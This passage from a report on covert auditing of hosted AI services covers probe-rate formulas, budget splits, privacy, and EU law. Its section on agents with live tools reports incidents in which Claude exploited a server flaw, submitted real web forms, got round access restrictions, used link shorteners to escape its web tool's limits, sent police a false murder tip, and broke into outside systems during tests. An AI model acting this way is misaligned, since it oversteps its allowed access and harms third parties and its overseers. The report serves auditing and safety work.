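λ* = √(θhD/c)

For a fault that raises the failure rate from 2 to 3 percent, D was about 6,200 at a rate of one false alarm per million probes. With the other values unchanged, the best rate rises to about 14,400 probes a day, which cost $144, and the mean delay is about ten hours.

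Probing with coding tasks is far more expensive. To detect a 4-point fall in MarginLab's pass rate, a cumulative sum chart needs about 3,500 runs if the auditor accepts one false alarm per 100,000 runs. At $2.50 a run, and with the same frequency and harm as before, the best rate is about 690 runs a day, which costs about $1,700. The mean delay is still about five days. At 50 runs a day, the delay would be ten weeks.

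Some faults clear up without help, which makes finding them less valuable. If an active fault has a steady chance of ending by itself, at a rate of m per day, it lasts 1/(λs + m) days on average. The best rate is then

√(θh/(cs)) − m/s

or zero if this is negative. In the main example, faults that would end by themselves after an average of two hours (m = 12) lower the best rate from 1,830 to about 630 probes a day. If they would last only an hour on average, probing costs more than it saves, unless finding one fault helps to prevent the next.

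A fault often reaches many customers at once, so they can save money by sharing an auditor. Suppose 100 customers would each lose $100 a day. A customer acting alone should send about 180 probes a day and would find the fault after 13 hours on average. If all 100 did this separately, they would spend a total of $183 a day. One auditor working for all of them should send 1,830 probes a day, for $18, and would find the fault in 1.3 hours on average. This works only if the fault also reaches the auditor's accounts, so the auditor should spread the probes over accounts like the customers'.

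The formula treats the fault rate θ as fixed, which is reasonable for accidental faults. If the provider might cheat, the auditor should send probes at the rate the formula gives or the rate needed to deter cheating, whichever is higher.

### Dividing a fixed budget

An auditor who divides requests into groups, so as not to miss a fault confined to one of them, has to decide how much to spend on each. One more dollar buys 1/c probes in a group, and each extra probe lowers the expected harm there by θh/(λ²s). The budget is best divided when an extra dollar would prevent the same amount of harm, θh/(cλ²s), in every group. The number of probes for each group should therefore be proportional to

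√(θh/(cs))

using that group's own values. The money for each group is proportional to √(θhc/s), so a group with costlier probes gets fewer of them but a larger share of the budget.

The table divides $30 a day among three groups, with s at 1 percent in each.

| Group | Faults | Harm per day of fault | Cost per probe | Probes a day | Spending a day | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | one in 30 days | $6,000 | $0.002 | 1,032 | $2.06 | 2.3 hours |
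| Long documents | one in 30 days | $3,000 | $0.05 | 146 | $7.30 | 16 hours |
| Tool use | one in 10 days | $4,000 | $0.10 | 206 | $20.64 | 12 hours |

The expected harm from undetected faults is $282 a day. It would be $355 if each group got the same number of probes, and $454 if each got the same amount of money. The budget in this example is too small, because another dollar a day would prevent about $9 of harm. The best budget would be $92 a day.

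The auditor can recalculate the split when the risks change. If a software update makes tool-use faults ten times as likely for a week, the number of tool-use probes should roughly triple relative to the other groups. If the budget stays at $30 a day, tool-use probes would rise from 206 to about 262 a day, and the other two groups would get about 60 percent fewer.

### Damage from agents with live tools

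An agent that can use the web may act on it during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took when it should not have:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
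- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form to say that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

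Damage can be common in tests that push a model hard. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs in UK AISI's security test of Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time.

Planning to keep the agent offline is not enough, because the plan can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts missed some tests that had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found no other incidents as serious.

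A developer or a government institute ran all of these tests and could read the transcripts afterwards. An outside auditor who probes a deployed agent may see only its final reply and never learn what it did. The safest probes use websites, mailboxes and accounts that the auditor owns, or tool results that the auditor's computer supplies. Even a probe without web tools can waste people's time, for example if a customer service chatbot passes an invented complaint to a member of staff.

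The auditor can add expected damage to c, the cost of a probe. If one agent probe in 10,000 does $500 of damage, c rises by $0.05. But nobody can put a sensible price on misleading a murder investigation, so the auditor should rule out probes that could mislead one.

### Privacy when probes reuse real requests

Real requests reused as probes can contain names, medical details or a company's private code. An audit like LINEUP, which sends a customer's whole conversation to the official service, also reveals these to a second company. Running a reference copy locally avoids that second disclosure, but is possible only for models with released weights.

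Removing names may not be enough, because an unusual illness or job can still identify someone. Careful checking soon costs more than the queries. If a person who earns $30 an hour spends 30 seconds on each request, the cost per probe, c, rises from $0.01 to $0.26 in the main example. The best rate then falls from 1,830 to about 360 probes a day, and the daily cost of probing rises from $18 to $93.

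### Contracts and European law

A provider's terms of service may forbid automated testing, multiple accounts or the publication of test results. Covert probing can involve all three, so an auditor who ignores the terms risks losing the accounts and possibly being sued. A large customer can negotiate the right to send unannounced probes from undisclosed accounts. The provider then knows that it will be tested but not which requests are tests, as at the Houston crime laboratory. Researchers rarely have such an agreement. Fang and colleagues limited the possible harm by sending small numbers of harmless factual questions and leaving the resellers' names out of their paper.

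*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to let their market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale follow EU rules, acquire samples "including under a cover identity". The authorities may also inspect and reverse-engineer the samples.

The EU's AI Act extends this power to AI. The European Commission's *Article 74* (online edition, as of July 2026) counts every AI system within the Act's scope as a product under the regulation and lets authorities use the sampling power remotely. It does not define a sample of a hosted service. A natural reading seems to include opening an account under another name and sending probes to the service, but a court might disagree.

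The power is meant for finding breaches of EU rules. A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model may break its contract or consumer law without breaking the AI Act. *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) quotes the Act's explanation that most AI systems face no specific requirements under it, although authorities may act against any system that presents a risk.

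Authorities must also act proportionately and follow data protection law, and a member state may require them to get a court's approval first. Under the regulation, they must choose their checks according to risk, based on possible hazards, complaints and the company's record. An auditor would use much the same information to estimate θ and h. When authorities find a breach, member states may let them recover the cost of testing from the company.

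The original wording of the European Union's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024) gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the same powers as national authorities when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. A chatbot from the model's own developer is an example. Neither law gives customers or independent researchers a similar right, so they depend on the provider's terms or an agreement with the provider.
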